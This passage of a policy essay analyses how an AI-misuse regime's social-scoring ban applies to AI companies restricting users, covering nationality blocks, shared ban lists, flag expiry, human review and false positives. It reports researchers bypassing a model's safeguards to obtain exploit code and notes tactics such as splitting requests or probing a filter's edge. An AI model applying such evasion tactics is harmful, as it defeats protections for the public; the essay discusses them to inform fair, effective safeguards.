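The odd result is that shutting out every French user is probably outside the ban, while a risk score that gives nationality a small weight and restricts only a few of them is probably prohibited. This is because the legislators were concerned about AI systems that build a profile of someone and then use it against them, and a rule based on nationality alone doesn't do that.

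A company that uses AI to guess users' nationality from months of their activity falls between these two. Its position would be much stronger if it used the guess only to decide whom to ask for a passport, and let everyone else keep using the service.

The order of June 2026 also shows why nationality is often a poor substitute for checking what people do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

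A bypass like this works for an American as well as for a foreigner. Even a foreign intelligence service, which the government could argue is the most dangerous kind of user, can hire an American or use a stolen account. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, regardless of the user's nationality, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, so every user was slightly inconvenienced instead of foreigners bearing the whole burden.

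If a company had to justify treating foreign users as more dangerous under the social scoring ban, this history would count against it, because a measure aimed at the dangerous request was available and took less than three weeks.

### Case 8: a permanent ban that every company enforces

Suppose one company's software flags a user, a reviewer permanently closes all his accounts, and every other large AI company then automatically refuses him. The first company may have had a good reason, but the others don't know that reason, so they would have trouble answering any of a regulator's questions.

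Sharing bans also multiplies mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban one harmless user in 10,000. Today a wrongly banned user can go to the other four. If all five enforce one another's bans, someone who uses all of them has about a one in 2,000 chance of losing every service through a single company's error. Under automatic sharing, each correction would also have to reach every company that had copied the ban. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026.

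There is still a serious argument for AI companies sharing information about users. OpenAI has found that malicious groups may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only a part that looks harmless. A user banned for trying to make a nerve agent can also open an account with a competitor the same day.

But permanent bans are less effective against such people than they appear. O'Leary acknowledged that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account despite OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return. A list shared across the industry would have the same weakness unless every company verified identities. Determined attackers would look for ways around it, while an innocent person who obeyed the ban would lose access to every AI service that used the list.

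AI companies already cooperate on a narrower problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. If they share the signs of an attack, each company can look for those signs among its own users and judge what it finds. Sharing names would be riskier, because a company might refuse someone help with biology for having copied another company's model. Copying a model breaks the terms of service and may cost the developer a lot of money, but it doesn't justify that refusal.

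A narrower list might pass if companies limited it to grave misuse that a human reviewer has confirmed, stated what the user did, removed entries after a set period and left each recipient to make its own decision. The table still marks it as only "arguable", because a company that refused someone on the list would also exclude them from lawful uses unrelated to the misuse.

The ban may not apply if no AI contributed to the original decision. For example, if a victim reported the user, a person investigated, and the companies kept the user's name on an ordinary list, data protection law would be the main constraint.

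A ban is also less severe if users can keep their work, and letting them do so barely reduces safety. Anthropic lets people with banned individual accounts log in to export their data, so a banned researcher doesn't also lose years of notes.

### Design choices and what they cost

Companies can avoid most of these legal problems by judging requests before they judge people. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the company has less need to decide what kind of person asked for it. But someone can split a project into requests that each pass the filter, so Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. A company that reviews history as a second layer, after filtering requests, needs to score fewer people than one that starts by assessing accounts.

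When a pattern justifies a restriction, the restriction should cover only the dangerous capability. The microbiologist would then have kept the stronger model for her lectures and letters. A real attacker would also keep a strong assistant for planning, translating and ordering equipment, and could try to approach the forbidden subject from a permitted one. A company may have to accept that risk while it has only a suspicion, and close the account when it has evidence.

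Limiting the data sources has a similar drawback. A company that never looks beyond its own service will miss a user who announces his plans on social media. It can miss fewer such users by letting a reviewer search for public threats after a serious flag.

Expiring flags help patient attackers. If flags disappear after 90 days, someone who asks one suspicious question every 100 days never has two flags on record at once. But that person gets only three or four answers a year. If building a biological weapon takes weeks or months of sustained AI use, as OpenAI expects, an expiry rule that forces attackers to work this slowly may reduce safety less than it seems to. The danger is greater when a single answer could do serious harm, and in those cases the company should rely on refusing the request.

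Telling users about a restriction lets attackers find where the filter begins, because they can change a prompt until the notice disappears. Anthropic partly deals with this through what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past the filter gets answers only to the harmless requests. The margin also means more refusals for honest users, so telling the microbiologist about her restriction may lead to a few more blocked questions for everyone in her field. That still seems better than a hidden restriction, because she can see a refusal and do something about it.

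Human review is slow and intrusive. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each of 10,000 flagged accounts, they would need 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. They would also read thousands of innocent people's conversations. An attacker could continue while his case waited in the queue, unless the company restricted him first. The work would stay manageable if reviewers handled only proposed suspensions and closures, and users could easily lift milder restrictions themselves.

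To measure false positives, a company has to investigate people it would otherwise have restricted without further review. This takes reviewers away from urgent cases, and publishing detailed results could show attackers which filters are weakest. But without these figures, the company can't prove to a regulator that its system works as intended. Anthropic already compares false positive rates across subject areas. It charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude answers, but only in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it says those rates are lowest. It could give the rates to a regulator or an independent auditor without publishing them.

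Keeping the record inside the service prevents one company's mistake from following a person to other services, but it also lets a banned attacker start again elsewhere with a clean history. Companies can recover some of the lost safety by sharing descriptions of new techniques, which would let a competitor recognise the same behaviour without knowing the user's name. They would still miss an attacker who changed his methods whenever he changed companies.
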